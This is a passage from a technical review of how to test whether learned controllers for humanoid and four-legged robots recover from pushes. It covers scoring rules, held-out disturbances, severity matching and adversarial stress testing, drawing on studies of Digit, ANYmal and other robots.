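Other figures in the same paper are harder to explain. Liu reports 85.0% success against a force of 150 N in one test and 93.5% in another, apparently under the same normal conditions, which is a larger gap than chance usually produces. The rate rose to 99% when the robot had low friction, delayed commands and extra mass together. Near a wall it was 100%, even for pushes away from the wall, when bracing against it should not help. The tests may have differed in ways that the paper does not describe.

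Force alone also describes the training pushes poorly, because it leaves out how long they lasted. Liu trained with forces of 50 to 200 N and tested with 50 to 300 N, so judged by force, most of the test seems to lie within the training range. But each training push lasted one control step, or 0.02 seconds, and delivered at most 4 N·s of momentum. If the paper describes the durations of the training and test pushes correctly, even the weakest test push delivered more momentum than the strongest training push.

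Lee and colleagues also report J₈₀, the largest impulse at which a controller still succeeds more than 80% of the time. It was 115.5 N·s for ADP and 99.0 N·s for AMP, an earlier method that rewards the robot for moving like recorded examples. They tested in steps of 0.5 m/s, or 16.5 N·s, so the reported 16.7% improvement is exactly one step. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that AMP's success rate at 99 N·s is 73.4%, which is below the 80% required for that J₈₀. Two separate sets of trials could differ this much by chance, but the threshold would then be uncertain by at least one step.

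Averaging over directions can also hide a weakness. A controller that survives every push from the front, back and left but only a quarter of those from the right has an average success rate of 81%, enough to pass the J₈₀ test. Separate success rates for each direction would show the weakness.

ADP's reported recovery time also depends on how often the robot fell. Lee and colleagues report an average of 2.48 seconds for ADP and 4.76 seconds for AMP, but these include a fixed penalty for each fall. The averages of the weakest controllers, which fell in nearly every trial, suggest that the penalty was about 11 seconds. If so, the robots that stayed up recovered in about 1.7 seconds with ADP and 2.5 seconds with AMP. ADP was still faster, but most of the reported difference came from its falling less often.

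### How the scoring rule changes the result

P-BFM uses an unusually precise rule for recovery from a push. The robot must return to within 30 degrees of its intended heading and 0.5 m/s of its intended horizontal velocity no later than five seconds after the push ends, then stay within both limits until the end of the ten-second trial. In an additional test with a balanced selection of movements, the controller recovered in 69.5% of trials. When Wang and colleagues shortened the deadline to three seconds, the rate on the same trials dropped to 57.0%.

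This rule does not require the robot to be upright. A robot lying on the floor could pass if it was meant to be nearly still and faced the right way, while a robot that stayed on its feet but turned by 40 degrees would fail. Wang and colleagues warn that their figure is not a general rate of recovery from falls. The figure also depends on how well the robot was moving before the push. PMT, one of the controllers they compared, had broken the limits before the push in 99% of trials, so its 1.1% recovery rate is weak evidence of how well it handles pushes.

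Fu and colleagues' tests on the real Tiangong show how much the choice of rule can matter. They kicked the robot from several directions and recorded every attempt:

| Robot was | Kicks | Stayed up | Fell and got up | Motor protection stopped the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 47 | 5 | 34 | 8 |
| Walking | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Running | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The standing robot was kicked 47 times, and its success rate depends on the scoring rule. The rate is 11% if every fall counts as a failure, and 83% if getting up again counts as a success. It rises to 100% if protective stops are also excluded, on the grounds that the controller had no chance to respond.

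Fu and colleagues varied the kicks by hand and did not measure the force, so Tiangong's better results in the table when walking than when standing may reflect weaker kicks rather than better balance. They state that the tests do not establish the largest force from which the robot can recover. The recordings still provide evidence, which a simulated score alone could not, that a robot of this size can get up and carry on after a real fall.

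Most of these scores also measure skills the controllers had practised. Liu, Chen and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues all included pushes in training, and Lee and colleagues trained all the controllers they compared on the same gradually changing set of pushes.

### Failures other than falls

Testers should count other failures after a push separately from falls, starting with excessive torque. A protective stop on the Tiangong robot is one such failure, because a robot that shuts down after a kick can no longer catch itself or continue its work.

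A controller with a higher success rate can also strain the motors more. Fu and colleagues compared ReLoco with HoST, an earlier method for standing up, by starting simulated robots from random fallen positions. HoST succeeded in 99.9% of trials and took 1.57 seconds on average, compared with 98.3% and 2.02 seconds for ReLoco. But HoST's peak torque averaged 400 N·m, the limit set in the simulator, while ReLoco's averaged 307 N·m. HoST also used more than three times as much mechanical energy. An engineer might reasonably prefer ReLoco for a real robot, even though it is slower.

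A count of falls can also miss self-collisions. The robot may strike one leg with the other during a crossing step, or hit its body with an arm swung for balance. Training programs often penalise such contacts. *Booster Gym* subtracts reward for collisions, and Liu's reward penalises a wrist hitting the torso. Liu's success rate does not count these contacts, so the tester has to log them during the test.

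The most serious failure may be when the robot regains its balance but steps on someone. The direction and strength of the push largely determine where the robot has to put its foot, which was 28 to 61 cm away in the example above. A robot shoved towards someone standing 40 cm in front of it may be unable to take a step long enough to stop the fall but short enough to miss them. None of the success rules compared above depends on where the foot lands or what the robot touches on the way.

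Cameras can help with fixed obstacles. In demonstrations by Wang and colleagues, a real G1 with a depth camera lifted its leg over a nearby block when kicked, and stepped up onto stairs instead of hitting their edges. People are harder to avoid because they move, and a robot has to treat them differently from furniture. RecoverFormer is designed to brace its hands against walls, railings and tables to avoid a fall, but bracing against a bystander could injure them.

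A tester can check for this without endangering anyone by placing a padded dummy beside the robot or marking an area of the floor that the robot must not enter. Some pushes should drive the robot towards the dummy or the marked area. The robot may have to fall to avoid hitting a person, so the tester has to decide before the first push whether falling or hitting the person counts as worse.

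## Separating unanticipated from anticipated disturbances

A robot that withstands a kick may have been trained on kicks, may have learned something useful from other disturbances, or may be strong enough that the kick hardly matters. A single success rate is not enough to distinguish these explanations, but a tester can do so by training several otherwise identical controllers on different disturbances, then testing them all on a disturbance that only some of them were trained on.

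### Setting up the comparison

The tester first records the training range. *PACE* (2026), a study of the four-legged Lite3, tabulates the physical quantities it randomised in training and states that some of its test conditions lie outside those ranges. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tests simulated humanoids first within the training ranges, then with motor behaviour, soft ground and altered feet that were not modelled in training. A full record of training would also include the pushes, random starting states and exploration noise.

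Next, the tester picks one type of disturbance to train on (A), such as a sideways push, and another to hold out (C), such as the sudden loss of a payload. The tester should choose C before training begins, so that nobody can pick it after seeing which disturbances the controller survives.

The tester then trains three controllers. The first, N, trains with neither disturbance, the second with A only, and the third with both A and C. Everything else has to stay the same, including the robot, the network, the reward, the amount of training and the effort spent on tuning. All three controllers then face C. If S_C is the success rate on C, the share of the possible gain that carries over from A is

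$$\text{share} = \frac{S_C(A) - S_C(N)}{S_C(A\text{ and }C) - S_C(N)}$$

The numerator is the improvement on C from practising A. The denominator is the improvement from practising C as well, which shows how much there was to gain.

The following figures are constructed to show the calculation and don't come from an experiment:

| Controller trained on | Success on A | Success on C |
|---|---|---|
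| Neither (N) | 40% | 40% |
| A only | 90% | 55% |
| A and C | 90% | 90% |

The share is (55 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.30. Practising A raised success on A by 50 percentage points but success on C, the held-out disturbance, by only 15. The controller with no practice already survives C 40% of the time, so most of the second controller's 55% success on C does not come from practising A. A tester who ran only the second controller would not have this baseline and might credit the success to its training.

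A share near 1 means practising A prepared the controller for C almost as well as practising C itself. A share near 0 means the benefit was specific to A. The share is negative if training on A makes the controller worse at handling C. Similarly, in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, a baseline trained with explicit perturbations did worse than one trained with standard domain randomisation. The paper suggests this was because training applied the perturbations inconsistently.

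The formula gives a meaningless share when training on C doesn't improve performance on C, because the denominator is then close to zero or negative. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, varied the strength of white noise in both training and testing on the cart-and-pole task. The controllers trained without noise almost always did best. Training noise helped slightly when strong noise acted directly on the pole, but noise in the sensor readings during training reduced the score to nearly zero. To test whether the noisy task simply needed more practice, the researchers doubled the training for one algorithm, PPO, but the controllers trained with noise still got worse. Because this can happen, testers should always report the three success rates alongside the share.

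### Matching severity

The formula uses results on C alone, but the answer still depends on how hard C is. If C is so gentle that the three controllers succeed 95%, 96% and 97% of the time, the share is 0.5, but it rests on differences of one percentage point. If C is so violent that every controller always falls, all three success rates are zero and the share can't be calculated. The tester also needs A and C to be about equally hard to compare the gains on each.

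The severity of a push and a lost payload cannot be compared directly, because they are measured in different units. The tester can instead compare how often each one makes a robot fall under a fixed reference controller. If the robot falls in 60% of runs after a sideways push of 25 N·s, and also in 60% of runs after losing a 6 kg load, the two disturbances are equally severe for that controller. Matching pushes and loads at several fall rates is useful, since the risk may rise steeply with the size of a push and slowly with the size of a load.

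The match depends on the reference controller. One trained on pushes withstands them more easily, so the tester will pair an ordinary payload with a very large push. A controller trained on neither disturbance avoids this problem, though its gait may still make it weaker against one than the other. Repeating the match with a second reference controller would show how much the result depends on the first.

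Guessing a disturbance's severity in advance is unreliable, partly because severity depends on where the disturbance enters and what form it takes. In the cart-and-pole tests, an impulse added to the sensor readings barely affected any controller, even at very high values, while a repeating sawtooth pattern added to the same readings quickly brought every score to zero. Glossop and colleagues tested each disturbance from levels that most controllers withstood up to levels at which all of them failed, so that a controller would not appear robust just because the test was mild.

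The tester should fix the disturbance levels before running the controllers under comparison. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, did this for GR00T N1.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They tested it on four simulated kitchen tasks with dimmer light, a turned camera, blurred images or a shifted starting position, each at three levels. They set the levels by checking that the images and starting positions were valid, without running the model, so its results could not influence how hard the tests were. But the levels are not comparable across disturbances, and the researchers warn that equal levels of blur and camera movement are not physically equivalent. Matching the levels with a reference controller before fixing them would make them comparable and still prevent the results of the controllers under comparison from influencing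 them.

Their study also shows how to reduce the effect of luck. They ran every episode twice, once with the disturbance and once without, from the same starting state and with the same random seed for the model. Under one camera change, 4 of the 80 episodes went from success to failure and 4 went from failure to success, so the success rate stayed the same. For a walking robot in simulation, the equivalent is to give all three controllers the same starting postures and moments of impact.

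Wang and colleagues also excluded tasks that the model could not do reliably when undisturbed, keeping only the four of 16 on which it succeeded in at least 12 of 20 undisturbed runs. They did not test two other models further because those succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 undisturbed runs. A controller that often falls while walking normally will also fall after a kick, and it would be a mistake to count that fall as a failure of robustness.

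### A precedent in image recognition

In *RobustNav*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) extended the use of held-out disturbances from image recognition to robots. They trained simulated robots to navigate apartments, then tested them with corrupted camera images and faulty movement. In one fault, the robot veered 10 degrees to one side whenever it tried to go straight, and in another, it could no longer turn in one direction. They took four of their seven image corruptions from ImageNet-C, a test of image classifiers on corrupted pictures, which they describe as the work closest to theirs. They also recommend that anyone using their test keep its corruptions out of training.

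*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measured how much an image classifier's practice on one distortion helps with others, using distortions optimised to cause mistakes. It scores a model on each unseen distortion by dividing the model's accuracy by the best accuracy that models trained on that distortion achieved, then multiplying by 100. This resembles the formula above but does not subtract the result of a model with no practice. In the constructed example, the controller trained on A would score 61 and the controller with no practice would score 44.

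Kang and colleagues trained classifiers on a distortion that can change each pixel by a limited amount. They then tested them on that distortion and on six others:

| Largest change per pixel in training | Score on the practised distortion | Average score on six others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training helped with the other distortions too. A score of 100 represents a model trained on the test distortion itself, so the share of the possible gain that carried over at level 4 was roughly (42.3 − 14.0)/(100 − 14.0) = 0.33. Harder training further raised the score on the training distortion but lowered the scores on the others, and at level 32 the share was about 0.21. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models had fitted the training distortion at the expense of the rest. If robots behave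 similarly, a developer who keeps strengthening the training pushes and tests only with pushes would see steady progress while the controller got worse at handling other disturbances. Classifying images differs greatly from keeping a robot upright, so this needs testing on robots.

They also matched severity, but they used models trained on each distortion. For each new distortion, they chose six strengths that were about as hard for models trained on it as six strengths of the standard distortion were for models trained on the standard one. This makes the distortions equally hard after training, whereas matching them with a reference controller that was not trained on them makes them equally hard before training. A disturbance that is easy to learn will look mild when severity is matched after training and may look severe when it is matched before, so testers need to report which method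 they used.

### Digit before and after retraining

No robot study discussed here trains all three controllers in the design above, but several include part of the comparison. Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of the difference between unpractised and practised disturbances in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*. They trained a controller for Digit in simulation and tested it on the real robot, then changed the training pushes to resemble the test and tested again.

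| | Force | Duration | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes in the first training | 200–800 N | 20 ms | 4–16 N·s |
| Tests on the real robot | 79–214 N | 200–500 ms | About 16–107 N·s |
| Pushes in the second training | 20–200 N | 200–500 ms | 4–100 N·s |
| Extra test after the second training | 258 N | 500 ms | 129 N·s |

In the first training, the simulator had a 1% chance of pushing the robot at each 20 ms control step, or about one push every two seconds. In the tests, a weight on a rope pulled the standing robot at a height of 1.22 m, and electronics released the rope after a set time. The researchers pulled the robot forwards, backwards and to each side. They planned five trials for each combination of force and duration, but stopped at the first fall to protect the robot.

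The strongest push in the first training had almost four times the force of the strongest pull in the tests, but the pulls lasted longer, and nearly all of them delivered more impulse than any push in that training. A 20 ms push is over by the time the network issues its next command, so the training prepared the controller to recover from a sudden change of velocity but not to respond to a force that was still acting. The strongest pull was about half the robot's weight. To hold still against it at a height of 1.22 m, an upright robot would have to move its centre of pressure by about 61 cm, far beyond its feet. It therefore has to lean into the pull or step, and it never needed to do either during a push in training.

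The first controller did better against forward and backward pulls than another learned controller that was rewarded for stepping in time with a clock, but it failed completely against the strongest and longest backward pull. Against sideways pulls, it failed some weaker ones while surviving some stronger ones. It also did better on one side than the other, even though training had included a term that encourages symmetrical behaviour. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since a controller that survives a given pull 80% of the time has only about a one in three chance of passing five trials in a row.

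Van Marum and colleagues concluded that the training pushes had been too limited. In earlier, informal tests, more varied pushes had seemed to make no difference, which is a good reason for the systematic test. They then trained a second controller with the same reward and with longer, weaker pushes, chosen to be "closer to the test distribution". It passed every test in every direction. It also withstood 258 N for half a second, the most the apparatus could deliver.

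The second result shows anticipated robustness, because the controller was trained on the same range of push durations as in the tests and nearly the whole range of forces. In terms of the formula, the second controller is close to one trained on A and C, and the first is close to one trained on A only. No controller was trained without pushes, so it isn't possible to calculate what share of the gain carried over from short pushes to long ones.

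The second controller's perfect score shows that Digit's motors and feet could withstand all these pulls, so the first controller's failures came from what it had learned. Training on pulls is also good engineering for a robot that people will lean on or pull. But the score is not evidence that the second controller would cope better than the first with a disturbance that neither was trained on, such as a jammed knee.

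The extra test at 258 N may have been no stronger than some of the training pushes, even though the listed maximum was 200 N. The researchers drew the forces "in all three dimensions", and if they drew each component separately, a diagonal push in the horizontal plane could reach 283 N.

Something else changed between the two controllers. To reduce drift, the researchers also made each simulated command last longer, from 40–100 control steps to 100–300, or from 0.8–2 seconds to 2–6 seconds. All the tests took place while the robot was commanded to stand. With the shorter commands, a half-second pull would take up at least a quarter of the time before the next command arrived, leaving little time to practise recovering in place. The longer commands may therefore account for part of the improvement. Training one more controller with only the pushes changed, and another with only the commands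 changed, would have separated the two effects. (The paper's general description of training already gives 2 to 6 seconds, so it is not certain how large this change was.)

### Pushes from untrained directions

Van Marum and colleagues changed the force, duration and command timing together. In a simulated experiment in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) restricted only the direction of the training pushes. They trained a simple controller for ANYmal with random forces that pointed within 45 degrees of the robot's forward-backward axis. They then pushed the robot from all sides and recorded the smallest constant force from each direction that made it fall.

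The controller was weak against purely sideways pushes, even though it had practised sideways forces of up to 71% of the maximum. Those forces came from diagonal pushes at up to 45 degrees from straight forwards or backwards, so they were always combined with a forward or backward force at least as large.

The researchers then trained an adversary to topple the robot, and it learned to push the robot to the left. After further training against this adversary, the controller withstood leftward pushes better but remained vulnerable to rightward ones. A second adversary learned to exploit that weakness, and another round of training improved the controller's resistance to pushes in both directions.

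A controller trained against pushes in one direction can remain vulnerable to pushes in the opposite direction, even on a robot like ANYmal, whose left and right sides are nearly mirror images. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a controller against an adversary that could apply sideways forces in only one direction. A new adversary that could push both ways made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing in the direction the first one could not use. A tester who holds out a direction should therefore report results for each side separately.

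This experiment gives clearer evidence than the Digit study that the missing directions caused the weakness. But Shi and colleagues did not compare the biased controller with one trained from the start on pushes in all directions, and each round of repair also added training time. They also had no version trained without pushes, so it is unclear whether training on forward and backward pushes had helped at all against sideways ones.

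### Controllers that had never been pushed

Controllers trained without disturbances can still handle them surprisingly well. In *Learning Quadruped Locomotion using Bio-Inspired Neural Networks with Intrinsic Rhythmicity* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2023), a network that generates its own stepping rhythm controls a simulated Jueying, a four-legged robot with a body mass of 42 kg. The researchers trained four versions, which set the stepping rate in different ways, on flat ground without pushes. They then sent the robot over bumps of up to 10 cm and up stairs with 5 cm steps, hit it with 5 kg cubes every four seconds, and loaded it with 20 kg. They report that all four versions coped with every test.

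If the same robot had been trained with pushes, its developers might have credited that training for its success with the load and the stairs. This is why the comparison needs a controller like N. If N already succeeds almost every time, training on other disturbances can barely raise the score, so a high score is weak evidence of what a controller has learned from them.

Two features of the study may explain much of the success. One is the strength of the robot, whose knee motors can deliver 130 N·m. If it trots with two feet on the ground and its hips half a metre above them, each supporting knee needs an average of about 68 N·m to carry the robot's weight and the 20 kg load, roughly half of what is available. A robot with weaker motors might fall under the same controller. Differences in success rates between robots can therefore reflect hardware as well as training, so all three controllers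 in the design have to run on the same robot.

The other is the range of starting states. Each training episode began with the robot already moving at between −1 and 5 m/s forwards and up to 1 m/s sideways, turning at up to half a revolution per second, and with its joints in random positions. Like Hwangbo and colleagues' ANYmal, the controllers had therefore practised recovering from the effects of a push, even though training included no pushes. To make sudden changes of velocity new to the controllers, a tester would have to start every training episode from normal walking or standing.

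The evidence is also thin. Yang and colleagues describe the results and show them in a video, but don't report the number of trials or the success rates. They don't state the speed of the cubes, so the impulse is unknown, and they have not run the controllers on a real robot. The study shows that controllers trained without pushes can survive some pushes, but not how large those pushes can be.

### Comparing different kinds of controller

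Developers often compare the robustness of different designs, and differences in practice are easiest to overlook in these comparisons. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, compared three designs on a simulated 15 kg Unitree Go2. In their own design, a learned network set the desired body motion, foot placement and stepping rate, and conventional software converted these into joint commands. The second design used conventional software throughout. In the third, a learned network set the joint angles directly, as in most of the controllers described so far.

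The researchers disturbed the robot with sudden jumps in velocity in six directions, including up and down, at ten sizes from 0.5 to 5 m/s. They ran each of the 60 combinations 100 times per controller. Their design survived 77.29% of the time on average, compared with 50.35% for the conventional software and 54.01% for direct joint control. All the controllers completed every undisturbed run, so poor walking did not cause the difference.

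But the new design's network had trained on the same kind of disturbance in the same six directions, at sizes that rose to 3 m/s during training. The disturbances in 36 of the 60 test combinations were no larger than that. The conventional software was not trained, and the direct joint controller followed an adapted version of a published training recipe instead of the same programme of pushes. The gap of about 27 percentage points between the new design and the conventional one therefore combines the effect of the design with the effect of training on similar disturbances.

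Banuş and colleagues warn that a joint controller could also be optimised for their protocol, that they did not match the controllers' training, and that the low score for direct joint control is not a limit of that approach. To separate the effect of the controller design from the effect of training on pushes, they would have to train the direct joint controller on the same pushes and train their own design without any.

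The test does show that their controller can handle larger jumps than it was trained on. It survived half of the leftward jumps at 4.19 m/s and half of the rightward ones at 3.80 m/s, while its training limit was 3 m/s. The researchers also replaced the jumps with forces that lasted 0.2 seconds and delivered the same impulse, and found similar trends. These forces are only modestly novel, since they move the robot in much the same way as the jumps. The researchers did not try them on the other two controllers, and they tested no disturbance that directly rotates the body.

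A comparison within their own design is better controlled. They retrained the network five times, each time removing one of the things it could adjust. Each version had the same disturbances and amount of training as the full one, so differences in training cannot explain the results. Average survival fell from 77.43% to 66.60% when the network could not adjust where the feet land, and by less than 2.5 percentage points when any one of the other adjustments was removed.

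Random variation between training runs can also create a false difference. Banuş and colleagues trained each learned design three times from different random starting points. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.15 percentage points for their design but 5.55 for direct joint control. With that much variation, an apparent gain of 15 points from practising A, as in the constructed example, could be several points too high or too low if the tester trained only one controller of each kind. The tester should train several of each kind and average their scores.

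### Using a test again

Even a well-chosen held-out disturbance loses its value as a test once it has guided development. In the Digit study, for example, van Marum and colleagues disclose that they adjusted the training pushes after seeing the test results. A developer can also tune to a test without training on it, by selecting the controller that scores best. Suppose that ten controllers each survive a held-out push 50% of the time, and a developer tests each of them 20 times and keeps the best. The winner will score about 67% on average through luck, although it is no better than the others. If the developer reports that score, it will overstate the controller's robustness to an untrained disturbance.

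Rules about training data alone cannot stop developers from tuning a controller to the test disturbances. Kang and colleagues advise developers not to train on their six test distortions but encourage training on others, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues make a similar recommendation for navigation. A developer could follow either recommendation and still use the test scores to choose between reward functions, network sizes or saved versions of a controller.

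A tester can protect the result by holding out a second type of disturbance, D, and running it only once, after all choices are final. The developers can then use C as often as they like, as long as they report it as a development test. For Digit, D might have been a pull while the robot was walking, or a blow to the hip. If the second controller had also done better than the first on D, that would have been evidence that the longer pushes taught it something more general. If D also leads to changes in training, the next version needs another held-out test.

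## Searching automatically for disturbances that cause failure

In most of the tests described so far, a person chose the strength, direction and duration of each push. An adversary can make these choices instead. Otomo and colleagues used this approach to search for harmful torque errors, but the errors stayed fixed throughout a walk. Disturbances that change from moment to moment are much harder to search for, because the number of possibilities multiplies at every time step.

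### Why random pushes miss rare sequences

Suppose a tester can set a forward force and a sideways force at each control step of a robot that receives 50 commands a second. Describing one second of pushing then takes 100 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10³⁰ different sequences.

Most of these sequences are harmless because the forces largely cancel out, as fast actuator noise does. Slower pushes cancel less, but they still have to be timed to the robot's stride to make it fall. Suppose the tester draws a new push five times a second, and the robot falls only if both forces are in the most harmful third of their range for seven pushes in a row. The chance of drawing such a sequence is 1 in 3¹⁴, or about one in 4.8 million, so a thousand random attempts would almost certainly miss it.

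### Training the adversary

In 2024, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find such sequences for ANYmal. Their adversary, a second neural network, receives the same observations as the walking controller, so it can time a disturbance to the stride. It chooses a new disturbance at every control step. The walking controller stays fixed while the adversary learns.

The adversary can change the operator's speed command, add an error to the robot's estimate of its own orientation, or apply outside forces. Each of these has a limit, because a force of 10,000 N would topple any robot of this size and reveal nothing about its controller. For their most demanding test, the researchers used these limits:

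| What the adversary changes | Largest change |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | 0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | 0.5 radians per second |
| Estimated roll, pitch and heading | 3° |
| Force on the feet | 15 N |

They also limited each value's change to a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so a disturbance needs at least 0.2 seconds to build from zero to full size. The 3° limit came from measurements on a robot walking across a flat indoor floor, where the orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost that much.

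The adversary's training objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\left(-1+r^{\text{aux}}_t\right)\right]-\lambda\prod_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert_\infty$$

where θ stands for the adversary's weights and θ_i for those in layer i. The −1 applies at every step until the robot falls, so the adversary gains by causing a fall early. Falls are rare at the start of training, and the auxiliary reward guides the adversary towards them:

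$$r^{\text{aux}}=c_1\,g_z+c_2\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2)+c_3\sum_j\max\left(0,\;\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_j^{\text{lim}}}-1\right)$$

The first term rewards tilting, because g_z rises from −1 when the robot is upright to 1 when it is upside down. The second rewards fast rolling and pitching, and the third rewards joint torques τ_j above their limits.

The last term of the objective is a smoothness penalty. Without it, the adversary tended to jump back and forth between the largest positive and negative values, which real orientation errors rarely do. The product of the layers' weight norms limits how much the adversary's output can change when its input changes slightly, so keeping this product small makes the disturbance vary more gradually.

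### Pushes that random tests and volunteers missed

Shi and colleagues first attacked a simple controller that walked ANYmal forwards at 0.4 m/s on flat ground in simulation. The adversary could push the trunk with up to 100 N along each axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50 kg robot. For comparison, they ran four standard tests within the same force range: a constant push of random size and direction, a new random push every two seconds, a maximum-size push in a new direction every two seconds, and a single 0.2-second impact.

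None of the standard tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made it fall every time. A thousand trials without a fall are good evidence that random pushes of these kinds topple the robot less than about 0.3% of the time, but they provide almost no evidence about pushes chosen to fit its movements. Besides observing the robot, the adversary could change the force far more often than any of the standard tests did, and the comparison does not show how much each advantage contributed to its success.

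People with relevant experience did little better than the random tests. The researchers asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, and could push the robot with up to 100 N and override its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and their robots stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary restricted to five changes a second, with no information about the joints, needed 1.38 seconds. The adversary had practised for much longer than the volunteers, so the test isn't a fair comparison of human and machine skill, but it does show that a controller can survive several hours of informal attempts by roboticists and still have a weakness that a program finds reliably.

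### Small errors in combination

The researchers then attacked a much stronger controller, which ANYmal robots had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition in which robots explored tunnels and caves. It had rarely failed in the field. Within the limits in the table above, the adversary failed to topple the robot when it could only change the commands, only change the orientation estimate, or only push the feet. Every combination of two or three of these disturbances made the robot fall, so testing each type separately would not have revealed the weakness.

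On the real robot, Shi and colleagues used only false commands and orientation errors, since they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in the laboratory, where they stopped the trial before the robot hit the ground. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, it kept walking in both. The agreement suggests that the weakness was not an artefact of the simulator, though they don't report how often they repeated the trials.

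An error of 3° is realistic in size, but the adversary also chose its timing and combined it with harmful commands. The researchers call the risk of such a failure in normal operation "non-negligible" but do not estimate it.

They then retrained the controller with a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. A new adversary could not topple the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood this attack while an operator disturbed it further. Retraining had little effect on normal walking, changing the average error in following speed commands by no more than 0.008 m/s on four kinds of simulated ground.

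### The smallest disturbance that causes a fall

A search can also produce a score for comparing controllers. If d_t is the force at step t, the smallest force limit at which some sequence topples the robot is

$$F_{\min}=\min_{d_1,\dots,d_T}\;\max_t\,|d_t|\quad\text{such that the robot falls}$$

A higher F_min means a more robust controller. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) instead plots the largest impulse that the two-legged robot Bolt withstood from each direction, based on more than 300 pushes. Bolt looked unusually robust to pushes from one direction, which the paper attributes to too few pushes from that side. The largest push survived can reflect luck, as it did with Digit, while F_min depends on the moment when the robot is most vulnerable.

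Shi and colleagues estimated this score for three versions of a controller. The first was trained without random disturbances, the second was trained with random pushes of up to 100 N that changed five times a second, and the third was trained further against an adversary. To estimate each score, they trained a separate adversary against that version and gradually reduced the adversary's force limit until the robot stayed up. Training with random pushes raised the force needed to make the robot fall, and training against an adversary raised it further.

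The version trained on random pushes still failed against an adversary limited to 100 N. It had been trained on pushes of that type and size, so it failed because the sequence was new.

The score is limited because nobody can try every sequence. Finding a fall at 80 N proves that F_min is at most 80 N, but a better search might find one at 50 N. The laboratory trial with 2° errors has the same limitation, because the researchers scaled down an attack learned with a 3° limit. An adversary trained specifically for 2° might have found a different sequence that worked.

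How much a failed search depends on the searcher is clear from what happened when the researchers changed the adversary's reward:

| Adversary's reward | Training iterations | Robot fell |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Without the tilting and shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| Without the torque term | 720 | Yes |
| Without the −1 for each step before a fall | 280 | No |
| Opposite of the walking controller's reward | 320 | No |

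The reward in the last row is the conventional choice for an adversary, but it discourages the adversary from causing falls, so a tester who used it would have concluded that the controller was safe. A fall ends the walking controller's penalties for poor speed and high torque. The adversary gains from those penalties, so it gets more reward by keeping the robot walking badly.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that an attack from earlier work made a four-legged robot slightly unsteady, while a new attack with the same size limit made it fall.

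A search that finds no failures is more convincing evidence of robustness if the same search can find a weakness the tester already knows about. Testers could check this on the ANYmal controller that was never trained on purely sideways pushes. Repeating the search from different starting points also helps, because each run tends to settle on one strategy. Shi and colleagues also changed the reward to obtain adversaries that made the trunk hit a front leg or overloaded a knee motor. A search for falls could miss these failures.

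### Adaptive stress testing

An older method looks for the most probable failure instead of the smallest disturbance. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, and others extended it to self-driving cars. The search treats the simulator as a black box. At each step it chooses a disturbance, and the simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains. In the notation used for robots above, the problem is

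$$\max_{d_1,\dots,d_T}\;P(d_1,\dots,d_T)\quad\text{such that } x_T\in E$$

where E is the set of failed states, such as a collision or a fall.

If the disturbances are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the logarithm of this probability is a constant minus

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_t d_t^2$$

The most probable failure is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squared forces. Under this measure, a push of 100 N for one step is as probable as a push of 50 N for four steps, although the longer push delivers twice the impulse. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) uses the same sum in a training method, where the adversary maximises the harm it causes per unit of total squared disturbance.

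Ranking failures by probability helps an engineer decide which to fix first, but the ranking is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities. If the disturbance model contains only small random noise, a kick appears as a long run of enormous errors, and the search will treat it as practically impossible. The method is therefore better at finding likely combinations of known disturbances than at judging disturbances the model leaves out.

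The reward for probable disturbances may also teach the program to choose only likely ones and never reach a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. They used an exploration algorithm that returns to promising states and continues from there, and it found collisions between a simulated car and a pedestrian that other learning methods missed.

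Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the original method tends to repeat the same kind of failure and to pick situations in which failure is unavoidable. For a robot, it would report pushes that no controller could survive. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures in one system that do not occur in another. Used on two controllers for the same robot, this version would find falls that at least one of them can avoid. It could also show whether retraining had introduced new weaknesses.

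### Humanoids and robot arms

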